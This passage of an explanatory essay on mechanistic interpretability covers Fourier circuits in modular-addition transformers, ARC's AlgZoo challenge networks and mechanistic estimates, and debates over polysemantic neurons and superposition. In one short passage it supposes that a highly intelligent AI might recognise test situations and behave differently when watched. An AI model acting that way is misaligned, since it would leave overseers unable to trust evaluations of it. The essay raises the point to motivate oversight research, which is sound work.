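Nanda and colleagues had noticed early on that the values inside the network rise and fall periodically as a or b increases. They studied this pattern with the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Applying it to the weights that turn the 113 symbols into vectors, they found sizeable components at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network make significant use of just five of them. The weights from the neurons to the logits are even more regular. They form a 113 by 512 table, but ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce it with a remainder of less than 0.55 percent of its size.

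The activations fit the algorithm too. Along each of those ten directions, the neurons' combined activity should follow cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), and these functions account for 93 to 98 percent of its variance. Most single neurons are also easy to describe, since a formula with only one frequency explains more than 85 percent of the variance for 433 of the 512. These neurons fall into groups by frequency, and each group affects the logits only at its own frequency. This is close to what Simon meant by near-decomposability, because each group works on its own version of the sum and the logits add the versions together.

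Nanda and colleagues then used ablations to test whether the network depends on this structure. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything else from the logits lowered the loss by 70 percent. When they replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3 percent and the accuracy didn't change. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the network did worse than random guessing.

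This is a strong result by the replacement standard. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95 percent of the variance in the logits, and using it in place of the real logits reduces the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The other 5 percent therefore seems to be mostly noise that made the network slightly worse. But the formula is not an exact description of the network, and predicting the network's own small errors would require the part that the formula leaves out. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by checking the explanation against a set of formal axioms. The explanation passed, but the tests that rounded intermediate values to a few discrete levels suggested that it doesn't fully capture the network's behaviour.

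### How the algorithm formed during training

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They measured how well each copy performed with only the five frequencies in its logits, and how well it performed on the training data without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it relied on them increasingly, although its results on unseen pairs hardly improved. The test loss fell suddenly only after that, as weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, removed what was left of the memorised solution.

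This is good evidence for the explanation, because it revealed thousands of steps of gradual change that the network's test results did not show. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. The measures require someone to analyse the finished network first, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the sudden improvement will come.

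According to *Where Grokking Happens* (2026), which followed several small transformers through grokking, the gradual change recodes a circuit that was already spread across the network during memorisation. The paper ruled out the possibility that a separate addition module grows next to a memorising one and then takes over.

### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) names the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described the Clock, and examines whether networks always find it. The Clock has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which attention heads can do. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained networks to add modulo 59 with fixed attention, so the heads could only add the two inputs with equal weight. These networks also reached perfect accuracy, but with a different procedure.

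In the second procedure, the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two positions on the circle, which usually lies inside the circle. In the example with seven positions, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, at 0.62 of the distance from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of 4 and 4 lies in the same direction, on the rim. The midpoint of 2 and 6 is on the opposite side of the centre, but on the same line through the centre. All pairs with the same sum share a line, so the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that replace negative numbers with zero.

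At each frequency, the Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a−b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

Here p is the modulus. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, this gives the right answer a score of 1.75 and the highest-scoring wrong answers 0.22. For 4 + 4, which has the same answer, the factor is 1 at every frequency, so the right answer scores 3 and the others −0.5, as with the Clock. The Pizza therefore separates the right answer less clearly when the two inputs are far apart on the circle. If they are almost opposite each other at one frequency, their midpoint is close to the centre and that frequency contributes almost nothing, so the scores depend on the other frequencies.

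Zhong and colleagues looked for this weakness in trained networks. They scored, from 0 to 1, how little the correct logit depends on the difference between a and b. A network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and an ordinary transformer 0.85. When they kept only one of the circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75 percent. They also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a fairly sharp transition between the two algorithms, at a point that depended on the network's width.

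Zhong and colleagues also reported a less famous and less encouraging result. Only about 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on the unseen pairs arranged the numbers on circles at all. Among those with two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 percent. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left analyzing these networks to future work.

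### One algorithm or two

A Pizza network can look like a Clock to someone who studies only its outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) fitted both formulas to the complete logits of a Pizza network, without isolating a circle first. The Clock formula explained 98 percent of the variance, against 86 percent for the Pizza formula. The Clock formula fitted better because most neurons carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave contributes most where the midpoint is near the centre, which is where the Pizza method is weak.

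Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and dispute that the Clock arises in practice. They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each kind, and examined the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points formed a disc, the shape expected from the Pizza. The objection is serious because the evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues' own networks. But the measured differences in the logits remain, so two networks may share this geometry and still differ later in the computation. In networks without attention that received the two inputs side by side instead of added together, the points formed a torus in four dimensions.

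*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers both. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. The exact theorem requires a modulus that splits into factors, but 59 and 113 are prime, so the proposed algorithm uses an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. A few frequencies give a few such sets, and the right answer is the one that belongs to all of them.

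Under this proposal, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan, just as two programs can search a graph in the same order but store their list of places to visit differently. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number used by their trained networks grows at the same rate. Replacing the first-layer neurons with simple sine waves usually didn't reduce accuracy in networks of one to four layers, with and without attention. With modulus 66, which does split into factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that match the exact theorem.

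There are reasons to be careful with the proposal. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact theorem, but switched to a looser template, which is easier to satisfy, when many frequencies didn't fit. The study of the disc shapes isn't independent support, because the two papers share most of their authors. McCracken and colleagues also admit that they can't explain one of their main findings. One-layer networks without attention that receive the raw symbols use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, but adding a second layer or a trainable representation of the symbols reduces this to a handful.

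If the proposal is right, networks can agree at one level and differ at the level below. Two networks can compute the same function by the same abstract plan and still combine their inputs by different procedures. Any abstraction layer hides such differences, but they still matter for some questions. The abstract plan gives no reason to expect trouble with inputs on opposite sides of the circle, while the Pizza description predicts it. Anyone who wants to know where a network is most likely to fail needs the lower level. (Whether a network can have several equally good descriptions at a single level is a separate question, and theorems exist on it.)

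### From explanations to proofs

Running a modular addition network on every input can prove that it is accurate, but this requires no understanding of how it works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposed grading explanations by the proofs they make possible. A correct explanation should allow a proof that takes much less computation than checking every case, and a more faithful explanation should allow the proof to guarantee higher accuracy. The method worked to some extent on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers and have attention heads but no neurons. Better explanations gave shorter proofs. The main obstacle was the leftover differences between the explanation and the actual weights. These differences have no known pattern, so the proof has to assume the worst about each one, and the worst cases accumulate. The part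 of the proof about what the heads copy from one position to another was also hard to shorten.

The block of neurons was the hard part of the modular addition network to explain. Yip and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues had described the signals that enter and leave this block, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had checked this step only by trying all inputs, which by Yip and colleagues' measure amounts to no understanding of the block.

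Their own explanation compares the neurons to rectangles under a curve. Each neuron has a phase φ, the position at which its wave starts, and the phases of the neurons in a group are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Each neuron therefore gives the height of a certain curve at one point, and the output weights add up these heights, which is how people estimate an area numerically. With infinitely many neurons the sum would become an integral with a known value:

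∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a+b−c))

The integral runs over a full circle, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and k here includes the factor 2π/p. The right-hand side is the Clock's score again.

This explanation allowed Yip and colleagues to bound the error of the neurons without running the network on every input. For the four frequencies of their main network, they proved upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error, where a bound of 1 would be uninformative. The actual error, which they found by trying all the inputs, is between 0.03 and 0.05, less than a tenth of what they could prove. They attributed the gap to their incomplete understanding of how overlaps and spaces between the rectangles cancel out. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and the input and output frequencies matched for every neuron in only 100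 of them.

The more recent *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the cancellation better, though in simpler networks, trained without attention on addition modulo 23. Each neuron gives a noisy and biased signal, but the phases are evenly spread, so the noise cancels as in a majority vote. The paper proves that this produces the right answer for neurons that square their input, although its experiments mostly used the usual kind. It also traces the frequencies to the start of training, when each neuron is a random mixture of waves. The wave that starts out strongest and best aligned grows fastest until it dominates. Chance therefore decides which frequencies a neuron uses, but the network's answers don't depend on that choice, whereas accidental details decided whether Thompson's circuit worked at all.

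### How far the success carries over

Several studies have found the same waves in other settings. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained three networks to add modulo 97, a transformer and two networks without attention. Five frequencies accounted for 98.5 percent of the strength of the number representation in the transformer and about 75 percent in the other two. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric identities in an image generator that does modular addition on images. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a transformer must first look up the values that the input assigns to symbols. Its attention heads fetch the values and pass them to a block of neurons that adds them. This result is the most encouraging of the three for anyone hoping to find modules, because lookup and addition happen in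 different parts of the network.

But all three studies are about modular addition. Results on related tasks are less settled. McCracken and colleagues recount a disagreement between two teams that reverse-engineered the same kind of small network. The first team generalised Nanda and colleagues' algorithm to other mathematical groups, including the ways of reordering a list, and reported that networks use it there. The second then trained networks on reordering under identical conditions and concluded that they use a different algorithm.

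People also worked out the mathematics of modular addition long ago. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on the importance of mathematical training, argues that Nanda and colleagues could decode the network only because they recognised Fourier structure. Jonas and Kording had said much the same about adders in the microprocessor. The objection is strong but not decisive, because the periodic patterns were visible before anyone knew what they meant, and nobody had described the Pizza before Zhong and colleagues worked it out from a trained network. But the Pizza uses the same circles as the Clock, and Zhong and colleagues didn't explain the networks without circles. They list finding and interpreting unfamiliar algorithms as an open challenge.

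The task is also convenient because it has 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can test every claim about the network on all of them, which nobody can do for a language model. There is therefore little risk that an explanation will miss unusual cases. Nanda and colleagues caution that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with a single circuit, and that larger models have more circuits, bigger ones, and harder tasks.

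## Very small networks set as a test of full understanding

The modular addition transformer has more than 130,000 weights in its block of neurons alone, yet a short formula covers most of what it computes. Some networks with a few hundred weights have been harder to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, released a collection of tiny trained networks as a challenge to anyone trying to understand neural networks completely. The collection contains transformers and recurrent networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to ARC's introductory post, *AlgZoo*, the largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully.

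ARC released the networks during a debate between researchers who want complete explanations and researchers who accept partial ones that are useful in practice. ARC thinks those who want complete explanations have spent too much effort on small parts of enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

### Finding the second-largest number

ARC trained the networks on four kinds of task. It has spent by far the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.4, 1.3, −0.2, the answer is the first position.

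These networks are recurrent, which means that they read the list one number at a time and keep a small memory, the hidden state, with one value for each neuron. The hidden state h starts at zero. Each new number x changes it according to the same rule:

new h = ReLU(W_hh · h + W_hi · x)

W_hi holds one weight per neuron for the incoming number, and W_hh holds one weight for every connection from a neuron to itself or another neuron. ReLU again replaces negative values with zero. After the network reads the last number, a third table of weights, W_oh, turns the hidden state into a logit for each position, and the position with the highest logit is its answer. A network with 16 neurons that reads ten numbers therefore has 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 parameters.

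ARC analysed three of these networks, using lists of random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero:

| Neurons | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% |

### Predicting accuracy from the weights

For ARC, explaining a trained network amounts to producing a mechanistic estimate, which is a prediction of how well the network performs, deduced from its weights instead of from its answers on examples. ARC says in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that it has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but its rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to the network's parts, so if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 examples, that isn't enough to assume that they do so in general.

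A bad mechanistic estimate is easy to produce. For example, someone who knows only that a network chooses between ten positions could estimate its accuracy at 10 percent. ARC therefore compares estimates with sampling, or running the network on random lists and counting the right answers. A good mechanistic estimate should have an average squared error no higher than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. Because a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over the altered networks.

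Sampling is hard to outperform on a network this small. One run of the 432-parameter network takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so 1,000 runs take about three million. Those runs would typically estimate the network's accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. A competing method has to produce an equally close estimate from the weights alone, using the same three million multiplications.

ARC also uses a stricter test, called surprise accounting, to decide whether it fully understands a network. The test adds up, in bits, the surprise from every check in the explanation that could have come out otherwise and any surprise about the network's accuracy that the explanation leaves. The explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training needed to arrive at the network.

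ARC wants mechanistic estimates, even though sampling takes little compute, partly because sampling can miss rare events. If a network does something dangerous on one input in a million, a thousand samples will almost certainly miss it. ARC also worries that a highly intelligent system might not be fooled by the situations testers set up for it. Unlike a compact proof, a mechanistic estimate doesn't have to allow for the worst case and only has to be close on average.

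### The network with ten parameters

The smallest of the three networks takes two numbers, a and then b, and has to identify the smaller one. ARC first rescaled the network's two neurons, which doesn't change its answers, so that one neuron adds each incoming number and the other subtracts it. Each neuron also subtracts some multiple of its own previous value and adds some multiple of the other neuron's previous value.

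The calculation is easiest to follow in a version that ARC built by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 5. After the first number, the neurons hold 3 and 0. After the second number, the first neuron holds −3 + 0 + 5 = 2, and the second gets 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The logit for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, or 2, and the logit for the second position is −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. For any a and b, the two logits are b − a and a − b, so this version never makes a mistake.

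The trained network is almost the same, but its weights don't balance exactly. The second logit minus the first is pa − qb, where p and q are positive numbers that depend on where a and b lie. ARC showed that there are six regions. In four of them, only one neuron is active at the end, and the answer is always right. In the other two, a and b have the same sign and are fairly close together, so both neurons are active. Whether the answer is right then depends on how close p is to q, and they agree to about one part in 2,048.

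This is enough to predict how often the network fails. It gives a wrong answer only when the point (a, b) falls in the thin slivers between the line a = b and the line pa = qb. With normally distributed inputs every direction from the origin is equally likely, so the error rate is the slivers' share of a full turn:

error rate ≈ 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

The measured rate is very close to this. ARC needed only a few arithmetic operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

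The explanation also passes surprise accounting. ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the regions where the answer is always right, and about 22 for the two close matches between p and q. Training plausibly had to do about 40 bits of selection to produce those matches, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

A shorter explanation would be that the network subtracts one number from the other and points to the smaller. This is true, but it fails ARC's standard because it doesn't explain why the network is ever wrong. It would also fit a network in which p and q differed by 10 percent, which would be wrong about 1.5 percent of the time, almost 200 times as often as this one. The accuracy depends on how well the weights balance, which the explanation leaves out.

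### Where checking every region stops working

ARC examined the ten-parameter network's regions one by one, which is close to brute force, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries among the weights. It produced two estimates that take different amounts of computation, and could roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than with the smaller one. It also used the analysis to build a network by hand with an accuracy of 99.99 percent instead of 98.5.

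In the 432-parameter network, 16 neurons can each be on or off at each of ten steps. That allows 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, too many to check one at a time even if most never occur. ARC therefore looked for features, as researchers do in larger models, and had some success.

Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, if it does. For a list that begins 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, the values are:

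| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The other 14 neurons have almost no influence on these two, so one can study the pair separately. Three more neurons build on the pair. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the second-latest number, and neuron 1 ignores the third-latest. A maximum that leaves out one number is useful for this task because it equals the second-largest number if the largest was left out, and the largest otherwise.

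ARC extended the idea into a handmade 22-neuron network that computes all ten of these maxima and reaches 99 percent accuracy. But this doesn't explain the trained network, which has only 16 neurons and so can't contain the whole design. Most of its remaining 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its own design. ARC's descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, with errors that matter more for the more complicated neurons, and ARC did not work out how these errors affect the final answer.

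ARC could describe part of the mechanism but could not derive the 95.3 percent figure. It says that matching sampling on this network, or on most of the larger ones in the collection, would be a major research breakthrough. It made the 432-parameter network its specific challenge to readers.

### What readers found

Two readers posted analyses in the comments under *AlgZoo*. One of them found that a simple formula describes the signals reaching neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8:

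signal ≈ a(δ) × M + b(δ) × max(S, 0)

M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is the number of steps since the largest appeared. Each neuron has its own coefficients a and b, which vary smoothly with δ. The formula explains 99.2 percent of the variance, or about 95 percent on some subsets of the inputs. The reader called it far from complete by ARC's standard. It came from fitting activations, and how the weights produce those activations is only partly explained. The reader had not examined ten of the other neurons and did not know how the network keeps track of where the second-largest number was.

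Martin Keane, the other reader, went further on that last question and found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list. Its final angle shows how long ago a number arrived, and the output weights convert this angle into a position. The network also has to distinguish lists in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from similar lists in which it comes after. The final states in these two cases differ by an offset about a quarter as large as the main spiral, and this offset pushes the answer towards the correct position.

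ARC asked whether Keane could use this to estimate the network's accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. In reply, Keane worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once that pattern is fixed, each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so the steps after the second of the two numbers combine into a single matrix. Each pair of positions has a different matrix, but the matrices are simpler than they might have been. Three directions explain 94 to 98 percent of the variance in the logits when the largest number comes first, and one direction explains 87 to 93 percent when it comes second.

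The formula Keane posted is progress on the mechanism, but it does not estimate the network's accuracy, and Keane was unsure whether it met ARC's request. It uses only the largest and second-largest numbers as inputs. Keane had earlier reported that the network is right 100 percent of the time when the other eight numbers are set to zero. Its mistakes must therefore come from the way those eight numbers disturb the calculation, which the formula leaves out. Hendrycks and Hiscott expected omitted interactions like these to decide failures, and they do even in this network of 16 neurons.

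### Larger networks that are easier to predict

ARC regards its own analysis of these networks as a warm-up. It wants an algorithm that produces mechanistic estimates automatically, and in May 2026 it reported one that outperforms sampling on much larger networks, as long as they are untrained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers networks made of plain layers of neurons with random weights. The algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the activations in each layer in turn, without running the network on any inputs.

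According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the computation on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. With about as much computation as N samples take, it also sometimes estimated the probability of events as rare as 1 in 100N to within 30 percent.

Such a network has about 330,000 weights, more than 700 times as many as the one ARC failed on, so the number of weights is evidently not the main difficulty. In a wide random network, each activation is a sum of many small contributions that mostly average out, as the temperatures do in Simon's building, so a few summary figures per layer capture much of the network's behavior. Training makes particular departures from this average important, and ARC's algorithm cannot determine which ones to follow. ARC hopes to supply this information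 as "advice", which it would update at each training step.

In June 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest for better estimates, again on random networks. The announcement still described the problem for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". The second phase runs until 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

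One entry from the first phase shows a weakness in judging methods by comparison with sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than plain sampling on 50 networks. The method runs every network on the same fixed set of carefully spaced inputs and speeds up the matrix multiplications, which requires no understanding of any individual network. The contest allows such methods, but they aren't mechanistic in ARC's sense, so a low error for a given amount of computation doesn't by itself show that someone has explained a network. Showing that depends on the rule against generalising from examples, which ARC cannot yet define.

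### No simpler layer, or too strict a standard?

The running maximum and the spiral each describe part of the 432-parameter network more simply than its weights do. They let a person ignore many individual weights, even though no designer put them there. Most of the neurons that ARC couldn't explain have dense connections, which could suggest that the network as a whole has no simpler description. Keane's finding that almost every ablation badly damages the network's accuracy could suggest the same. But ablation is weak evidence here, because single lesions often stopped every game on the 6502 too, despite its clean modules.

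The finished weights may also be the wrong thing to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. ARC notes that nobody could analyse a network whose weights had been scrambled like this, which is one reason it wants to record structure as training creates it. There is no sign that ordinary training does anything so deliberate. Still, Thompson and Layzell learned a lot about the tone circuit from its ancestors, whereas ARC analysed only the final weights of the 432-parameter network.

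The opposite conclusion, that ARC requires more than engineers require of their own machines, is true of its most general conjecture, which ARC itself calls "bold". The conjecture implies that someone with enough information about how two chess-playing networks were trained could estimate how often one beats the other without having them play, whereas an engineer would run the games.

For a single digital part, though, engineers meet ARC's standard without noticing. Saying that the 6502's adder adds two bytes predicts an accuracy of 100 percent, and the prediction is right because the chip's logic levels keep small differences between transistors from changing the result. The short description of the ten-parameter network fails because nothing in that network keeps the small difference between p and q from affecting the output. ARC's standard is hard to meet where a layer is only approximate,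 which is also where someone relying on the layer would want to know how often it fails. The standard is less demanding than full derivation in one respect, since it requires the overall error rate but not a list of the inputs that cause errors.

The 432-parameter network seems to have simpler layers, but the known ones don't explain its mistakes. A better description might, but only a few people have published attempts. ARC expects that success would require combining features with the symmetry methods it used on the smaller networks, mostly by algorithm.

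ARC argues that fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. But larger networks are not necessarily harder to explain, since a language model doesn't have to find the second-largest number with only 16 neurons. ARC's handmade network, which has six more neurons than the trained one, is more accurate and easier to understand. The trained network may be hard to understand partly because it has so few neurons. Training wider networks on the same lists of ten numbers would test this with little compute.

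## The neuron that fires for cats and cars

ARC could not describe most of the neurons in its 432-parameter network. They may have no simple description, or nobody may have found it yet. The same question applies to unit 55 of layer 4e in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. This neuron responds strongly to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It became the best-known polysemantic neuron, and many researchers took it as evidence that networks use the same unit to detect unrelated things. If they do, researchers have to untangle a network before they can study its parts. In October 2026, someone who had helped spread this interpretation argued instead that the neuron detects a single thing.

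### Five features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap.

A small example has two neurons and five features. The two neurons' activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, and the five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. To store the features of an input, the network adds up their arrows. To check for one feature, it measures how far the sum extends in the direction of that feature's arrow.

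If only feature 1 is present, its reading is 1. The neighbouring arrows overlap with it, so features 2 and 5 each get a reading of cos 72° = 0.31 although they are absent. Features 3 and 4 get cos 144° = −0.81. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero, which leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others.

The method fails when features 1 and 3 occur together:

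| Present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Feature 2 is absent but now has the highest reading. It is the only feature left after the subtraction, so both real features are lost and a false one remains.

This arrangement works better the rarer the features are. If each of the five features occurs independently in 1 percent of inputs, two or more occur together in only about one input in 1,000, so the network can store five features instead of two and they almost never interfere with each other. If each occurs in half of all inputs, two or more occur together 81 percent of the time, and the arrangement is useless. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they can fit a huge number of directions that overlap much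 less than the arrows of the pentagon.

Superposition would be a problem for anyone studying single neurons. Rotating the whole pentagon leaves the readings unchanged but changes which features each neuron responds to. Each neuron's mixture of features is therefore arbitrary, and knowing one of them doesn't help identify the others.

### Untangling with a second network

Researchers try to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes a vector of activations x and rewrites it as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

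f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, the list f gives the strength of each direction, and x̂ is the rewritten version of x. Training reduces the sum

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises differences between x and x̂. The second favours descriptions that use few directions, and λ sets the balance between the two.

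For the pentagon, the ideal dictionary contains the five arrows. When one feature is present, the shortest description is the right one. But when features 1 and 3 are both present, their arrows add up to 0.62 times the arrow of feature 2. The true description, features 1 and 3, has a total strength of 2, while the false one, feature 2 alone, has a total of 0.62, so the second term favours the false one. A sparse autoencoder can therefore undo superposition only to the extent that the features are rare.

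The method has had some success on InceptionV1 itself. Gorton (2024) used it to find curve detectors that researchers had not found by examining single neurons, filling gaps in the known set, and to split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret. The additional curve detectors suggest that some of the network's features don't line up with its neurons. The split neurons are weaker evidence for superposition, because a neuron with several related uses could also be split this way.

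Sparse autoencoders also have serious problems. The rewritten activations never match the originals exactly, and putting them back into the network usually makes its predictions worse. By the replacement standard, the dictionary leaves out something the network uses. A larger dictionary also tends to split one feature into several narrower ones, so the list of features depends partly on the size the researcher chose.

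More worryingly, sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, can get interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. One possible reason is that text consists of many sparse features and a random network passes much of this structure on. If so, a readable feature may describe the text rather than anything the network learned to do. Some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but you often can't tell from the usual average scores whether a particular autoencoder has found them.

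### Cats, cars and the letter V

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and previously studied InceptionV1 with Chris Olah at OpenAI. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

He had seen the grid of images that excite the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times before he asked what single thing they might have in common. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, he then saw almost instantly that the neuron detects a V shape. He also reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

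The V-detector description can be tested, because a V detector and a cat-and-car detector should respond differently to other images. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that V-shaped flames excite it and rounded shapes inhibit it. These cases are better evidence than the cats and cars, which any new description had to fit. Later layers can still tell a cat from a car by combining this neuron with others, such as those that respond to fur or wheels.

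By contrast, *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article in the journal Distill, had concluded that a family of neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves and have no meaningful second function. Edges and angles excite them weakly, which the article describes as a natural extension of how the network detects curves.

The early evidence for superposition also included a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This matters because storing a feature in superposition is only useful if a later part of the network reads it out, as in the pentagon.

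In the last layer of the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding improvements that researchers have since developed to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a larger one has several for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, the smallest versions should instead have combined the most unrelated things.

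These experiments suggest that a shortage of neurons doesn't force a network to mix unrelated things. They give less support to the essay's title, because a network whose late layers become clean only after its architecture is changed was not already clean. Cammarata answers that even the original architecture doesn't produce knots. When he retrained it and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they had expanded to cover related features. Most of this rests on his own judgement of which neurons are interpretable, but he has put the retrained network online for others to check.

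### How a neuron could collect several meanings

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one use and, during training, gains new uses that build on earlier ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who looked only at the trained neuron, "iy" and "do it yourself" would seem unrelated.

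Recursive generalization puts several things into one neuron because they are similar in how the network represents them, whereas superposition does so because they rarely occur together. Under recursive generalization, knowing one meaning therefore helps a researcher find the rest. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly for "pr", but also for some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both also involved "pr" words.

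However, a determined observer can find something in common in almost any list. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, illustrates Cammarata's idea with a hypothetical neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. The example shows how people could overlook a neuron's single meaning, but also how easily they could invent one after seeing the list. Chains like the one from "iy" to "do it yourself" are even more flexible, because the two ends need not share anything.

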